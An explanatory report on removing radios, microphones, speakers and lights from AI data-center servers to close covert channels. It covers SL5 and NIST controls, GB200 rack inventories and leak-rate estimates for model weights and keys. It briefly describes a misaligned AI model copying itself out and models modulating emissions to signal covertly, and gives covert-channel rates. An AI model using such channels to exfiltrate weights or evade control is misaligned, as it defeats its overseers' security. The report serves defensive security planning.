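# Removing radios, speakers, microphones and indicator lights from AI servers

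## What is removed, why, and which rules ask for it

An accelerator server is a computer built around graphics processors (GPUs) or other chips made for training and running AI models. A large AI data center holds thousands of these machines. Each one also contains minor parts, such as small lights that show a technician which machine has failed, temperature sensors, a buzzer on some boards, and occasionally an unused Wi-Fi or Bluetooth chip. Some security plans for AI data centers call for servers without radios or microphones, and the strictest versions also exclude speakers and visible lights.

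Removing these parts helps isolate the servers. A company that fears the theft of its AI models can put the servers that hold them on a network with no connection to the outside world, an arrangement called an air gap. An air gap stops ordinary network traffic, but it doesn't stop a radio chip on a server board from transmitting or someone from seeing an indicator light across the room. A security team that has paid for an air gap therefore has reason to check what else in the building can send or receive signals.

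The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small, separate computer on the server board that keeps running when the rest of the machine is off. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how administrators use it to monitor, restart and troubleshoot a server remotely, over a dedicated management network and without help from the server's operating system. They can also use it to install firmware (the low-level software built into hardware) and control how the machine starts up. The BMC collects readings of temperature, power draw and fan speed. An attacker who takes it over gains all of these abilities and, on many boards, control of the front-panel lights. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker in the firmware remains there even after a complete reinstallation of the operating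 system.

### Code that is already inside

Removing radios and lights from an isolated machine does not keep intruders out, so it makes sense only on the assumption that malicious code is already running there. That assumption is plausible because software, data and hardware all have to enter an isolated site for it to be of any use. Guo and Tomlinson describe an incident in December 2022 in which attackers got a malicious package named torchtriton into the dependencies of PyTorch, an open-source framework used in much AI work. An engineer who copied an affected build across an air gap that month would have brought the package in with it. According to the same draft, state attackers also target servers, accelerators and networking gear to plant backdoors, and fast-growing demand has left the hardware supply chain poorly secured.

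The most detailed account of the attacker comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. Its draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers operations by about 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, who work for years with budgets of up to $1 billion. It also counts a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, although version 0.1 has no measures specific to that case. The task force concedes that the best available screening of incoming data is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, so it is prudent to plan for an attacker's code getting inside.

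Once the code is in place, the attackers still need a way to get information out, instructions in, or both. A large model is far too big to send out through a blinking light, but a cryptographic key is short, and it may be all that a thief with an encrypted copy of the model still needs. Leaks get most of the attention, but incoming signals arguably deserve as much. Code with no incoming channel can only follow a plan fixed in advance. Attackers who can reach it can choose when to corrupt a training run, or change the target after learning something new. Thiergart and colleagues aim to protect the models' integrity and availability as well as their confidentiality, so a part that only receives signals is a problem for them too.

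A covert channel is a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it, such as a status light that malware blinks in a pattern. A forgotten Wi-Fi chip is an ordinary channel that nobody authorized. The distinction has little effect on what defenders need to remove, but it explains why existing rules deal with radios much better than with lights, since regulators have long known that radios communicate.

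### Where the listener would be

The task force's design puts several barriers between a signal and anyone trying to receive it. Its isolated network is housed in Red Zones, rooms built to an adapted form of the US government's standards for facilities that handle intelligence material. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them, in which case they need radio and optical shielding. The walls muffle sound, radio shielding keeps electromagnetic signals in, and power conditioning stops anyone from reading activity off the power line. Servers with direct access to the protected models, which the draft places in Weight Enclaves, also go into shielded racks that must cut radio signals by 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. This is a ten-billion-fold reduction in power, over a range that includes the 2.4 and 5 gigahertz bands of ordinary Wi-Fi.

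So why bother with a chip on a board, if the walls already do the job?

One reason to remove these parts is that the receiver may be inside the facility. Thiergart and colleagues divide the isolated network into Weight Enclaves, which run only tested and signed code, and a less restricted wider network, where researchers and AI models acting as researchers can try things quickly. Some of the code in the wider network has not been through full human review. A hardware limiter caps how much data can leave an enclave per unit of time, and Thiergart and colleagues intend this cap to hold even if every other measure fails. But two servers in the same hall, on opposite sides of the boundary, could pass data by radio or sound without the limiter counting it. Removing radios matters more the closer such servers are to each other, and the draft doesn't specify whether an enclave needs its own rack,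 room or building.

The remaining protection depends on staff and closed doors. Thiergart and colleagues allow only the most thoroughly vetted staff into a Red Zone without an escort, and require two authorized people to be present at all times. These are sensible precautions against someone carrying in a receiver, but Thiergart and colleagues also call private-sector vetting inherently limited. A shielded rack blocks signals only while its door is shut, and someone has to open it to repair a server.

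Removing these parts doesn't stop the signals that a server gives off merely by running. Processors, cables and power supplies radiate, fans make noise, and no buyer can order a server without them. One reason Thiergart and colleagues give for the shielded racks is that advanced AI models might modulate electromagnetic emissions to communicate covertly. Removal takes away only the components that are good at signaling or sensing, and leaves the rest to walls, shielding and supervision.

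### Parts that send and parts that receive

Lights and buzzers only send signals, so an attacker could use them to leak data from a server but not to send it commands. A microphone only receives, so it could let commands in but not data out. Radios do both, which is one reason every rule-writer starts with them.

For sound, it helps to consider the whole hall rather than one machine, because an isolated server can signal another only if the first has a speaker and the second has a microphone. If the operator removes every microphone in the hall, that link fails even where speakers remain. A visitor's phone would still pick up sound from the speakers, however, so the case for removing them depends on how strictly the site controls what people carry in. The distinction between speakers and microphones is also not strict, since a loudspeaker is built much like a microphone and some audio circuits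 allow it to work as one.

The table sets the parts beside the task force's draft as it stood in March 2026.

| Part | What it can do | Rule in Thiergart and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi and Bluetooth radios | Send and receive | Not permitted; staff must physically remove or disable the capability |
| Microphones and cameras | Receive | Not permitted in Red Zones |
| Temperature, vibration and similar sensors | Receive | None |
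| Speakers and buzzers | Send (a few designs can also receive) | None |
| Indicator lights | Send | None |

### The SL5 draft

The name Security Level 5 (SL5) comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. Nevo explains in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the report defined a series of security thresholds for AI systems, with SL5 at the top. Thiergart and colleagues describe SL5 as a posture that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. This definition describes an attacker but doesn't specify which chips a purchasing department should leave off a board. The task force's draft is an attempt to derive such requirements from it.

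The draft works as an overlay on NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the catalog of security controls that US federal agencies use and many companies borrow. Many of its controls have blanks for each organization to fill. Control SC-15(3) requires organizations to disable or remove "collaborative computing devices and applications" from systems they specify, in secure work areas they specify. Thiergart and colleagues specify all systems and devices in Red Zones. Their own added guidance bars wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing from Red Zones, and calls for all equipment to be "hardwired with wireless capabilities physically removed or disabled".

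The last two words of that quotation let a buyer comply either by switching off a Wi-Fi chip in a settings menu or by using a board that never had one, though the difference may matter a lot to an attacker who controls the BMC. A government authority must accredit a government facility of this type, but the SL5 draft gives that role to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

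The microphone ban is better read as covering a microphone soldered inside a server, because of the phrase "all systems and devices". This is not certain, since NIST wrote SC-15(3) with meeting rooms in mind and gives eavesdropping on conversations as the reason for it. A buyer who wants microphones excluded should therefore name them in the server specification.

Version 0.1 doesn't mention indicator lights or speakers inside servers. This is probably at least partly because the control began as a rule against eavesdropping, and lights and speakers cannot eavesdrop. The task force also describes the draft as a partial overlay, limited to measures that take years to prepare, and expects to add many more controls. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that the task force considers lights harmless. It is still some evidence, because changing the boards of tens of thousands of servers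 needs a long lead time, so the draft would be expected to include it if the task force thought it mattered much. The draft does include shielded windows and soundproof walls, which deal with light and sound at the edge of the room.

The task force has since revised the text. The web edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is dated June 4, 2026, and has 43 controls in 10 families, the same number as the March version. The wording of individual controls may still have changed, so anyone who copies SC-15(3) into a contract should take it from the current edition.

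The draft is voluntary. It lists security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, as contributors, but states that being listed does not mean endorsement. The goal is to let AI companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch it on within six months of deciding to. This timetable is the practical reason to raise the matter with suppliers now, because a company that buys servers with radios and then has six months to remove them will have to alter machines already installed in racks.

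### NIST's own controls

On its own, the NIST catalog addresses the same parts in several ways, none of them designed for a server in a locked hall.

The closest match for a radio is AC-18(3), an enhancement of the control on wireless access. It requires organizations to disable built-in wireless networking that they do not intend to use before they issue or deploy the equipment. This fits a server better than SC-15(3) does, because it covers embedded hardware and sets a deadline that a purchasing team can meet when equipment arrives. However, it requires only that the radio be disabled, not removed. AC-18(3) is not among the 43 controls in the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full standard on top of existing high-security baselines, so the full standard will probably include it.

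For microphones and cameras, the parent control, *SC-15 Collaborative Computing Devices and Applications*, is less strict than its third enhancement. It requires organizations to prohibit remote activation, with any exceptions they define, and to give people who are physically present a clear sign that a device is in use. That suits a conference room, but in a data center aisle at night there is nobody to see the sign. The sign may well also be an indicator light, which is one of the parts being removed.

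A separate control, *SC-42 Sensor Capability and Data*, covers sensors. Its options include a ban on remotely activating "environmental sensing capabilities" on an organization's systems, which could include the vibration sensor in a server. NIST's accompanying discussion is about phones and tablets, and its examples are microphones, cameras and GPS receivers. The text would allow an operator to apply SC-42 to servers, but that would go beyond what NIST evidently intended. A blanket ban would also cut off the temperature readings that BMCs collect, which staff need to run the cooling.

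Control CM-7 is based on the principle of least functionality, which holds that a system should offer only the capabilities its mission needs. That principle covers an unused buzzer as well as an unused network port. CM-7(5), the enhancement that Thiergart and colleagues adopt, is about software. It requires organizations to block every program they have not explicitly approved, and NIST's discussion includes drivers among the items they can control this way. Leaving the Wi-Fi driver off the approved list keeps an uncompromised operating system from using the radio, but it does not restrain code that has already bypassed the list.

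The manual of New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) restricts radio devices partly because many of them can connect to IT equipment and bridge air gaps. It requires agencies to keep such devices out of secure areas at the classifications Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, unless the accrediting authority allows them, and recommends doing so for everything else. The rule covers devices that people bring in, so it is hard to apply to a radio built into a new server, which staff checking for phones at the door could miss.

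### NIST's draft on AI data centers

The newest of these documents, a draft by Guo and Tomlinson that NIST published as SP 800-239 in July 2026, does not appear to settle the question. NIST intends it to lay the groundwork for security guidelines specific to AI data centers, in response to a call in the US government's AI Action Plan for technical standards for high-security sites. The draft covers topics from prompt injection to rented hardware that several customers share, and it treats the BMC and other firmware as one of the most significant areas of risk.

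They do not mention radios, microphones, speakers, indicator lights or covert channels, and they do not treat sensors as a risk. They mention air-gapping once, as something operators sometimes need to keep training data clean and legally compliant. The passage closest to the SL5 draft's concerns is a remark that some high-security data centers can limit how fast data passes through their gateways.

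This is partly because Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment and leave the building, the supply chain and personnel to a parallel effort. A radio on a server board is part of a compute node, so it clearly falls within their subject, but the usual remedies, a shielded room or a purchasing rule, belong to the parallel effort. Each team could reasonably assume that the other is handling it.

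The July version of Guo and Tomlinson's text is labeled an initial public draft, and NIST took public comments on it until September 25, 2026, so it may still change. For now, a buyer who wants to cite a federal document when asking a manufacturer for servers without radios has to use the general catalog. For servers without speakers or lights, the buyer will have to argue from least functionality or write the requirement from scratch.

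## Finding the radios, audio parts, sensors and lights in an accelerator server

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is a convenient machine to inventory from documents, because its manuals are public and it fills a whole rack that works as one large computer. The *DGX GB200 User Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025), which covers the version NVIDIA sells under its own name, lists 18 compute trays, nine switch trays that connect the GPUs to one another, two ordinary network switches for management, and eight power shelves. Each compute tray is a flat box with two processors and four GPUs, and counts as one accelerator server.

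NVIDIA's guide covers the ports well but gives little detail on the lights. Lenovo's documents describe the lights better, but for the rack it sells based on the GB300, the GB200's successor. That rack also has 18 compute trays, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, part of the company's planning material for GB300 clusters. The GB300 tray has newer GPUs and network cards, but its ports and drive bays are similar enough that Lenovo's descriptions are a fair guide to both trays.

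### The compute tray, part by part

The front edge of the main board has the connectors a technician uses. Lenovo's *Compute tray front view* shows a USB 3.0 port, a smaller USB port for debugging, a Mini DisplayPort for a monitor, two Ethernet jacks, network cards and drive bays. Lenovo lists no antenna, speaker, buzzer or microphone. The USB port deserves some attention because anyone with access to it can plug in a Wi-Fi adapter the size of a fingernail. The monitor port matters less, but DisplayPort cables can also carry sound, and a monitor on a service cart may have speakers.

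The GB200 tray has four management processors, more than the one BMC usually assumed per server. One is a BMC, and another, the host management controller, manages the GPU side. The other two are BMCs on the tray's two BlueField-3 cards, which are network cards with their own computers on board. NVIDIA documents only wired connections for these four processors.

Some servers have the BMC on a separate card instead of the main board. NVIDIA puts the BMC of the DGX B300, a server in the more traditional single-box style, on a replaceable card called a Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module (DC-SCM). The format comes from the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body that publishes shared specifications for data center hardware. A separate card is easier to inspect and swap, but it is easy to forget, because photographing and approving the main board doesn't cover it. A repair technician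 may later replace the card with a spare from a different batch.

The front control panel has four lights. According to Lenovo's *Compute tray LEDs*, they show power, faults, the state of the links between GPUs, and the machine's identity. The identity light flashes blue so that a technician can find the right tray among identical ones. Software controls this light by design. According to Lenovo's *Front LEDs*, administrators can turn on the identity light of another Lenovo GPU server remotely through its BMC.

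The network cards add a two-color light for each of the tray's four fastest ports. These lights blink at different speeds depending on how the link is running, and an administrator can make one blink to help a colleague find the port. Lenovo lists no lights for the BlueField card or the Ethernet jacks, but both very probably have them. Most Ethernet jacks on servers have a pair, and Lenovo documents an activity light on the management jack of the other GPU server.

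The drives have more lights than any other part of the tray. Each has one light for health and another for activity, so a tray with all eight bays full has 16 drive lights. NVIDIA's version uses only the odd-numbered slots for these drives, which leaves four drives and eight lights per tray (*DGX GB200 Service Manual*, NVIDIA, 2025). The activity light also changes from green to white when it is unsafe to pull the drive out, so removing this light deprives technicians of that warning. Buyers should find out whether the lights are built into the tray or the drive, because if they are in the drive, a replacement could bring them back.

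The GPU board sits under cold plates inside the closed tray. Lenovo's manuals show no externally visible light for it except the link light on the front panel. Circuit boards often also have small diagnostic lights, but the lid hides them, so they matter only during repairs.

The only noisy parts listed in Lenovo's *Technical specifications* for the tray are eight small fans. Some other boards, mostly older server and workstation designs, have a buzzer that beeps when the machine fails to start, so an operator with mixed equipment will need to check each model. The buzzer is usually a black cylinder about a centimeter across, and board manuals often mark its position on the layout drawing.

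The documented sensors measure temperature, power, fan speed and leaks. Neither company lists a microphone, camera, light sensor or motion sensor. Storage servers elsewhere on the isolated network may have vibration sensors, because mechanical hard disks for data centers commonly contain them to help keep the disk's head on track when neighboring disks vibrate. The GB200 tray uses solid-state drives, which have no moving parts and don't need these sensors.

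### The rest of the rack

A buyer who checks only the servers will miss much of the equipment. Lenovo's *NVLink switch tray front view* shows seven lights on each tray that links the GPUs, one each for power, identity and status, and four for the cable cartridges at the back. The tray also has a USB port, a jack for a leak detection system and its own BMC.

The management switches have more lights than anything else in the rack. Lenovo's *Management switch LEDs* lists four for the whole switch (status, fans, power and identity), plus lights for every port. The switch has 48 copper management ports and four faster ones, so the front panel has at least 56 lights.

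The power shelves convert the building's alternating current into direct current for the trays. Each of the eight shelves holds six power supplies, and each supply has a light that is green when it is working and amber when it has failed. Each shelf also has a management module with its own light and network cable. In NVIDIA's official repair procedure, technicians find a failed supply or module by looking for the amber light.

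The module is a full computer, at least in newer equipment. The power shelf that Flex makes for NVIDIA's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has a controller with an Ethernet jack, remote firmware updates and a chip from ASPEED, whose chips also run the BMCs in many servers. There is no good reason for a checklist to cover the BMCs in servers but skip the ones in power equipment.

### How many lights, and on how many machines

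The table totals the lights in a GB200 rack as NVIDIA sells it, with four cache drives in each compute tray. The number of lights per unit comes from Lenovo's pages and NVIDIA's service manual. The total is based on the assumption that NVIDIA's two management switches resemble the one Lenovo documents, which Lenovo Press identifies as an NVIDIA SN2201.

The first count includes only lights that the manuals list, and assumes one per port or power supply where the number is unclear. The second is a rough upper estimate that assumes full drive bays, two lights on every Ethernet jack, one on each of the two fast ports of both BlueField cards, and three on every power supply. Lenovo's *Power supply LEDs* lists three per power supply for an older GPU server, while NVIDIA's *Power Supply Replacement* guide for the DGX B300 lists two.

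| Equipment | Units in a rack | Listed lights per unit | Listed lights per rack | Upper estimate per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trays | 18 | 16 | 288 | 648 |
| GPU-link switch trays | 9 | 7 | 63 | 117 |
| Management switches | 2 | 56 | 112 | 212 |
| Power supplies | 48 | 1 | 48 | 144 |
| Power shelf management modules | 8 | 1 | 8 | 24 |
| Total | | | 519 | 1,145 |

One rack has between 500 and 1,150 lights, not counting those inside the closed trays. The number depends mostly on how many drives the buyer installs and how many lights the ports have.

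At 18 to a rack, a fleet of 20,000 compute trays would fill about 1,111 racks and contain 80,000 GPUs. NVIDIA puts the power consumption of one rack at roughly 120 kilowatts, so the fleet would draw about 133 megawatts before cooling. This is a large site, but AI companies already operate bigger ones.

The fleet has about 577,000 listed lights, with an upper estimate of about 1.3 million. The compute trays have 320,000 of the listed lights, half of them on drives. The other 257,000, or 45 percent, are on switches and power equipment, so a purchase order for "servers without indicator lights" would leave nearly half of the listed lights in place. The two management switches in each rack have more lights than the nine trays linking the GPUs.

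About 99,000 management processors also need tracking: 80,000 in the compute trays, 10,000 in the GPU-link switch trays and nearly 9,000 in the power shelves.

The count excludes the larger network switches that connect racks to each other, storage servers, the servers that run the cluster, and cooling equipment, all of which also have lights. A site with many traditional single-box GPU servers will have a different total, but not a small one. Lenovo's *Front view* of one such server shows four lights on the control panel and two for each of 16 drive bays, which makes 36 on the front alone when the bays are full.

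### Is there a radio to remove?

In the GB200 and GB300 racks, every port on the trays takes a cable, and neither NVIDIA nor Lenovo documents a Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or cellular part in any of the equipment in the table. A security team would do better to write the absence of radios into the contract and then check the hardware than to budget for removing them. The check is needed because a radio could be present without appearing in any document.

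The manuals' legal pages offer some further, though imperfect, evidence. NVIDIA declares the product a Class A digital device under US radio rules, the category for commercial equipment that gives off radio energy as a side effect of running. A product with a Wi-Fi transmitter would normally also need certification for the transmitter, and NVIDIA mentions none.

However, the compliance chapter of the GB200 guide begins by naming a different product, the older DGX H100/H200 server. It also cites Directive 2014/53/EU, the EU's law on radio equipment, for the product's European safety mark. Taken literally, the citation would mean the machine contains a radio.

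NVIDIA's citation of the EU radio directive almost certainly doesn't mean the server contains a radio. NVIDIA also lists the EU directives on electromagnetic compatibility and low-voltage equipment, which don't apply to products under the radio directive because it has its own versions of those requirements. The British list has no radio regulations either. The likeliest explanation is that someone copied the wrong directive number, possibly years ago, and nobody noticed. The safety chapter of NVIDIA's service manual similarly includes advice that is out of place for a 120-kilowatt rack, such as disconnecting the telephone line from the modem during an electrical storm.

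These mistakes are harmless in themselves, but they show that manufacturers reuse text across products, so a manual is weaker evidence about a particular machine than it looks. The EU declaration of conformity is a better document to ask for. It is a signed legal statement for a specific product and lists the directives that apply, so a radio should show up there.

### Dell's Quick Sync

Some servers have a documented radio, and the best-known example is Dell's. Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2018) explain in *Understanding Quick Sync 2 for Dell EMC PowerEdge 14th Gen Servers* that in 2014 Dell introduced a front cover with a near-field communication (NFC) chip, the very short-range radio used for contactless payment. An administrator could hold an Android phone to the server and set the address and password of its BMC, which Dell calls iDRAC. The cover fit three server models, and customers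 had to buy it with the machine.

Dell then redesigned the system as Quick Sync 2, a small Bluetooth and Wi-Fi module on the server's left mounting ear. Bluetooth Low Energy handles the first connection and routine settings. Its signal reaches about one meter until the phone has authenticated, and typically about ten meters after that. The 2.4 gigahertz Wi-Fi turns on when the user needs to move more data, for example to watch a video of the last crash or open a remote console.

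Malhotra and colleagues describe how an administrator can use the module from a phone to change the BMC's main password, choose which device the server starts from, alter startup settings and turn the power on and off. By design, the module adds a radio to the same controller whose takeover Guo and Tomlinson worry about.

Dell built several protections into the module. Someone has to press a button on the front of the server to activate it, the connection is encrypted, and the module switches off after a period without activity. Customers can loosen these protections. One setting lets anyone nearby with a phone read the server's health, inventory and logs without a password. Another disables the timeout, so the radio stays on until someone deactivates it. The button protects better against a stranger with a phone than against malicious code in the BMC, because the BMC is part of the system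 the button protects. Dell's engineers would have to say whether compromised firmware could activate the radio without the button, and an air-gapped site shouldn't have to rely on their answer.

It is less clear whether the module is available on Dell's AI servers. The 2018 list names 11 rack servers and one tower. It includes the R940xa, which has room for GPUs, but none of the XE series that Dell now sells for AI work. The omission is little evidence that the XE servers lack the module, because the list is older than they are and Dell offered it only as a set of examples. Dell's user's guide for iDRAC10, the newest version of the controller, still has a chapter called "Using Quick Sync 2", so the product still exists. But many servers use that controller, so the chapter doesn't show that any particular AI server accepts the module.

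Malhotra and colleagues suggest asking Dell for the current list of compatible models, which is the practical course. Quick Sync 2 is a separate item on the order, so a buyer can leave it out. Customers can also shut the server down and fit the module later, so a machine that arrived without a radio may have one two years afterward. If fitted, the module is in the left ear.

### Radios at the edges of the job

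Asset tags are easy to overlook because they are stickers. Some operators and manufacturers track inventory with radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, which let anyone with a reader identify the equipment from a short distance without opening a door. Most of these tags have no battery and no connection to the server's circuits, so malicious code on the server can't use an ordinary one to send anything. A site that strictly bans radio devices may want plain barcodes, which are also cheaper.

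Edge servers are small machines for shops, factories and phone masts, where there may be no network cable. Some are available with Wi-Fi or cellular modules, and a few have motion sensors to detect theft. An AI training hall would rarely contain one, but the same site could easily have one as a monitoring or gateway computer.

Desk-side AI machines are a more realistic problem. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI developers, has built-in Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. It runs much of the same software as the big racks, so a researcher might reasonably want to connect one to the isolated network to test code before using expensive hardware. That would put an accelerator server with two radios on a network whose other machines have none.

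### A microphone that came with the board

The best example of how an unwanted part gets into a data center is a much cheaper device, the NanoKVM from the Chinese company Sipeed. It is one of the newer KVM (keyboard, video and mouse) switches that work over a network. An administrator connects it to a computer's video and USB ports and can then control the machine remotely, even before the operating system starts. It costs around €30 to €60. In *Risks of OOB Access via IP KVM Devices*, a note for the SANS Institute, a security training organization, Ullrich (2026) points out that comparable remote access used to require server-grade hardware costing several hundred dollars a machine.

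In February 2025 a Slovenian security researcher published an analysis of the device, and Tom's Hardware's *February report from researcher found Chinese KVM had an unclearly documented microphone* (2025) brought the case to a wider audience that December. According to the article, early units had a preset password and remote login switched on, and they contained a tiny microphone and the standard software for recording from it. The researcher showed that someone who logged in could record sound in the room and copy it off the device.

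Sipeed denied hiding the microphone. The NanoKVM uses a ready-made board called the LicheeRV Nano, whose specifications listed the microphone from the start. At launch, the NanoKVM's documentation page did not mention the microphone but linked to the board's documentation. Sipeed also argued that its high-resolution product photos had always shown the part. It has since added the microphone to the NanoKVM page and to its retail listings for the models that have one. Tom's Hardware reported that many of the security problems now have fixes, but it could not confirm that all of them do.

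A determined buyer could have found the microphone by following a link and reading a component's specifications. But hardly anybody does this for a €50 accessory, and the people who bought one thought they were buying a remote keyboard. Ullrich, who has no stake in the dispute, also thinks the microphone is there because Sipeed builds cameras around the same board.

In written answers published in NAS Compares' *NanoKVM (Original) and it's 'Secret' Microphone*, Sipeed said that the base board already comes in four versions: basic, with Ethernet, with Wi-Fi, and with both. Each further option, such as leaving out the microphone, would double the number of versions to make and stock. Leaving the microphone and speaker circuits on every board costs slightly more in parts but makes stocking much simpler. The NanoKVM models for which Sipeed designed a dedicated board have no microphone, because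 there was no reason to add one.

Sipeed also told NAS Compares that the microphone makes no difference to security, because an attacker could use it only after taking over the NanoKVM, and could by then record through the connected PC's microphone anyway. That argument is reasonable for an office computer but fails for an accelerator server, which has no microphone, so the NanoKVM would add the only one. The company has said it will drop the microphone from the next batch, but describes this as a matter of users' peace of mind.

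Accelerator servers have little need for a NanoKVM, because their BMCs already provide remote control. The risk is greater for the smaller equipment around them. Environmental monitors, door controllers, cooling controls and one-off test rigs often contain general-purpose computer boards, because designing a new board for a few hundred units makes no commercial sense. Any of these boards might have a microphone, a Bluetooth chip or a Wi-Fi option that the finished product never uses. For example, a manufacturer that ran short of the Ethernet version of the LicheeRV Nano could substitute the version with both Ethernet and Wi-Fi. The product would work exactly as before, and the customer might never hear about the change.

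For this reason, an inventory should cover the computer board inside each device that will sit in or near the rack. The supplier should identify the board, its exact version and the maker's specification for it, so that the buyer can see what parts it contains. The BMC cards in the servers are worth checking in the same way. NVIDIA and the big server companies have more control over their designs than Sipeed, and no evidence suggests that their cards contain a microphone. But makers standardize these cards for use in more than one machine, so an unneeded part on a card ends up in every machine that uses it.

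## Deciding which removals are worth making

Radios are the most important parts to remove, followed by audio parts and then lights. The first two would help an attacker most, but an accelerator server is least likely to have them. NVIDIA and Lenovo document no radio, microphone or speaker in their GB200 and GB300 racks, while one of these racks has at least 500 lights. A security team that set priorities by the number of parts would therefore spend nearly all its effort on lights. The temperature sensors should stay.

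The order of removals depends on how fast a part can carry data, how far, whether it works in both directions, and what an attacker has to place nearby to receive the signal. The defender can't judge whether a part is fast enough to matter without knowing what the attacker wants to move, because a rate far too slow for one secret can be more than enough for another.

### Weights, keys and the secrets in between

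Suppose malicious code can send 1,000 bits a second over a covert channel. A one-terabyte file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, contains 8 trillion bits and would take about 250 years to send, while a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second.

A channel this slow is hardly a threat to weights, so closing it gains little. Slowing the channel doesn't protect keys, though, because even at one bit a second the key leaks in just over four minutes. A defender has to close the channel completely or keep the key away from the malicious code.

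The 250-year figure is for a single channel that runs day and night without errors. A smaller model, a faster channel or several channels at once would shorten the time in proportion. At 100,000 bits a second, the highest rate for a status light in the sources used here, the same file takes about two and a half years. That is slow, but Thiergart and colleagues expect attackers who work for years.

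The quarter-second figure depends on bigger assumptions, since a key is useful only to someone who has the encrypted weights. An attacker could plausibly get them. Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted physical media for any transfer out of a Weight Enclave that exceeds its bandwidth limit, so people will sometimes carry encrypted copies out of the room. Changing the key after a theft doesn't help, because the old key still opens the stolen copy.

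The malicious code must also be able to read the key. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that store keys in protected hardware and decrypt data only inside the chip, where a compromised host computer can't reach it. They note that current products fall short. In NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, memory isolation depends on a protected environment in the main processor as well as on the accelerator. Fixing this would probably protect a company more than removing every indicator light in the hall.

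Many secrets are bigger than a key and much smaller than a model. A channel carrying 1,000 bits a second could leak a hundred pages of plain text in about 40 minutes and ten megabytes of source code in about 22 hours. Thiergart and colleagues count AI research and software among the assets to protect, and they let the choice of building standards depend on whether a company fears only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, stolen research and AI systems acting on their own. The number of parts to remove should depend on the same threats. A company that worries only about weights, and has its keys locked inside the chips, can tolerate slow channels that would be unacceptable to one with valuable research on the same network.

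### Radios

Radios are the only removable parts that could transmit a model's weights in a practical time. At 100 megabits a second, a modest speed for Wi-Fi, a terabyte takes about 22 hours. At one megabit a second, a basic Bluetooth speed, it takes about three months. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth can both send and receive data through ordinary walls, and the device at the other end can be any laptop or phone.

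Research on air gaps mostly assumes that the computers have no radios. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) lists it as a precondition that the isolated computers use only Ethernet cables, with no Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. It then describes only what an attacker might try when the computers have no radio.

With no radio in the documented racks, USB ports deserve at least as much attention as the lights. In *Mind The Gap*, Guri (2024) cites a count of more than 17 known malware frameworks built to attack air-gapped networks. The best-known cases he describes, Stuxnet and the Agent.btz infection of US military networks, involved USB drives. His evidence for light, sound and heat comes from laboratory experiments. This doesn't prove that nobody has used a light, because a successful secret operation would not appear in the public record. But a flash drive can hold a terabyte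 and fits in a pocket, so closing USB ports is a higher priority than removing lights.

### Microphones, speakers and sensors

Speakers send data much more slowly than radios but also work in both directions. Park and colleagues report ranges of more than 8 meters and times of 2 to 20 seconds to send 256 bits, which is enough for a key or a short command. The receiver can be another computer or a phone.

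Banning microphones alone doesn't close this channel. Guri cites an experiment in which two computers exchanged data through their speakers, with no microphone on either. A buyer could follow the SL5 draft exactly and still keep speakers that let two older machines communicate. Excluding speakers too takes one more line in the specification. A buzzer on an older board is a lesser concern, because a part designed to beep is unlikely to match the published figures, which are for ordinary computer speakers.

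Cameras are a problem with the data hall rather than the server. According to Park and colleagues, security cameras can transfer data over more than 30 meters, taking 12 to 13 seconds to send 256 bits out and 3 seconds to bring them in. Cameras can also record every light in an aisle. The SL5 draft bars them from Red Zones, but an ordinary commercial data center has many. An operator who keeps them should put them on a network that the isolated machines can't reach and, where possible, point them at doors rather than racks.

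Temperature sensors are among the parts least worth removing. According to Park and colleagues, two neighboring computers can signal to each other through heat, but only within 40 centimeters and at no more than 8 bits an hour. Sending a 256-bit key would take at least 32 hours, and that risk is too small to justify losing the readings that control the cooling.

Vibration is not much better for an attacker. It carries about half a bit a second, and the result depends heavily on the surface between the two devices. Vibration sensors in storage servers can stay unless the servers sit right beside an enclave boundary. Edge servers with motion sensors are easier to keep out altogether.

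### Indicator lights

Research on status lights began with equipment that few AI data centers still own. Loughry and Umphress (2002), in *Information Leakage from Optical Emanations*, examined 164 lights on 39 devices, including modems, routers, disk drives and printers. They sorted the lights into classes by what an observer could learn:

| Class | What the light follows | Example | Risk, in their rating |
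|---|---|---|---|
| I | The state of the device | Power light | Low |
| II | How busy the device is | Disk activity light | Medium |
| III | The data itself | "Transmitted data" light on a modem | High |

A Class III light flickers in step with the data, so anyone who records it can reconstruct what passed through the device. Loughry and Umphress found such lights on 14 of the 39 devices they tested, and could read data from at least 20 meters away without malware.

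The 36 percent figure is a poor guide to a modern AI hall, because the devices with Class III lights were modems, router ports and other equipment handling slow serial connections. Nearly all the flickering lights in a GB200 rack are on drives and network ports, and no storage device or local network card had a Class III light. Loughry and Umphress suggest that this is because makers of network chips stretch each flash to at least several milliseconds so that people can see it, which makes the light too slow to follow the data.

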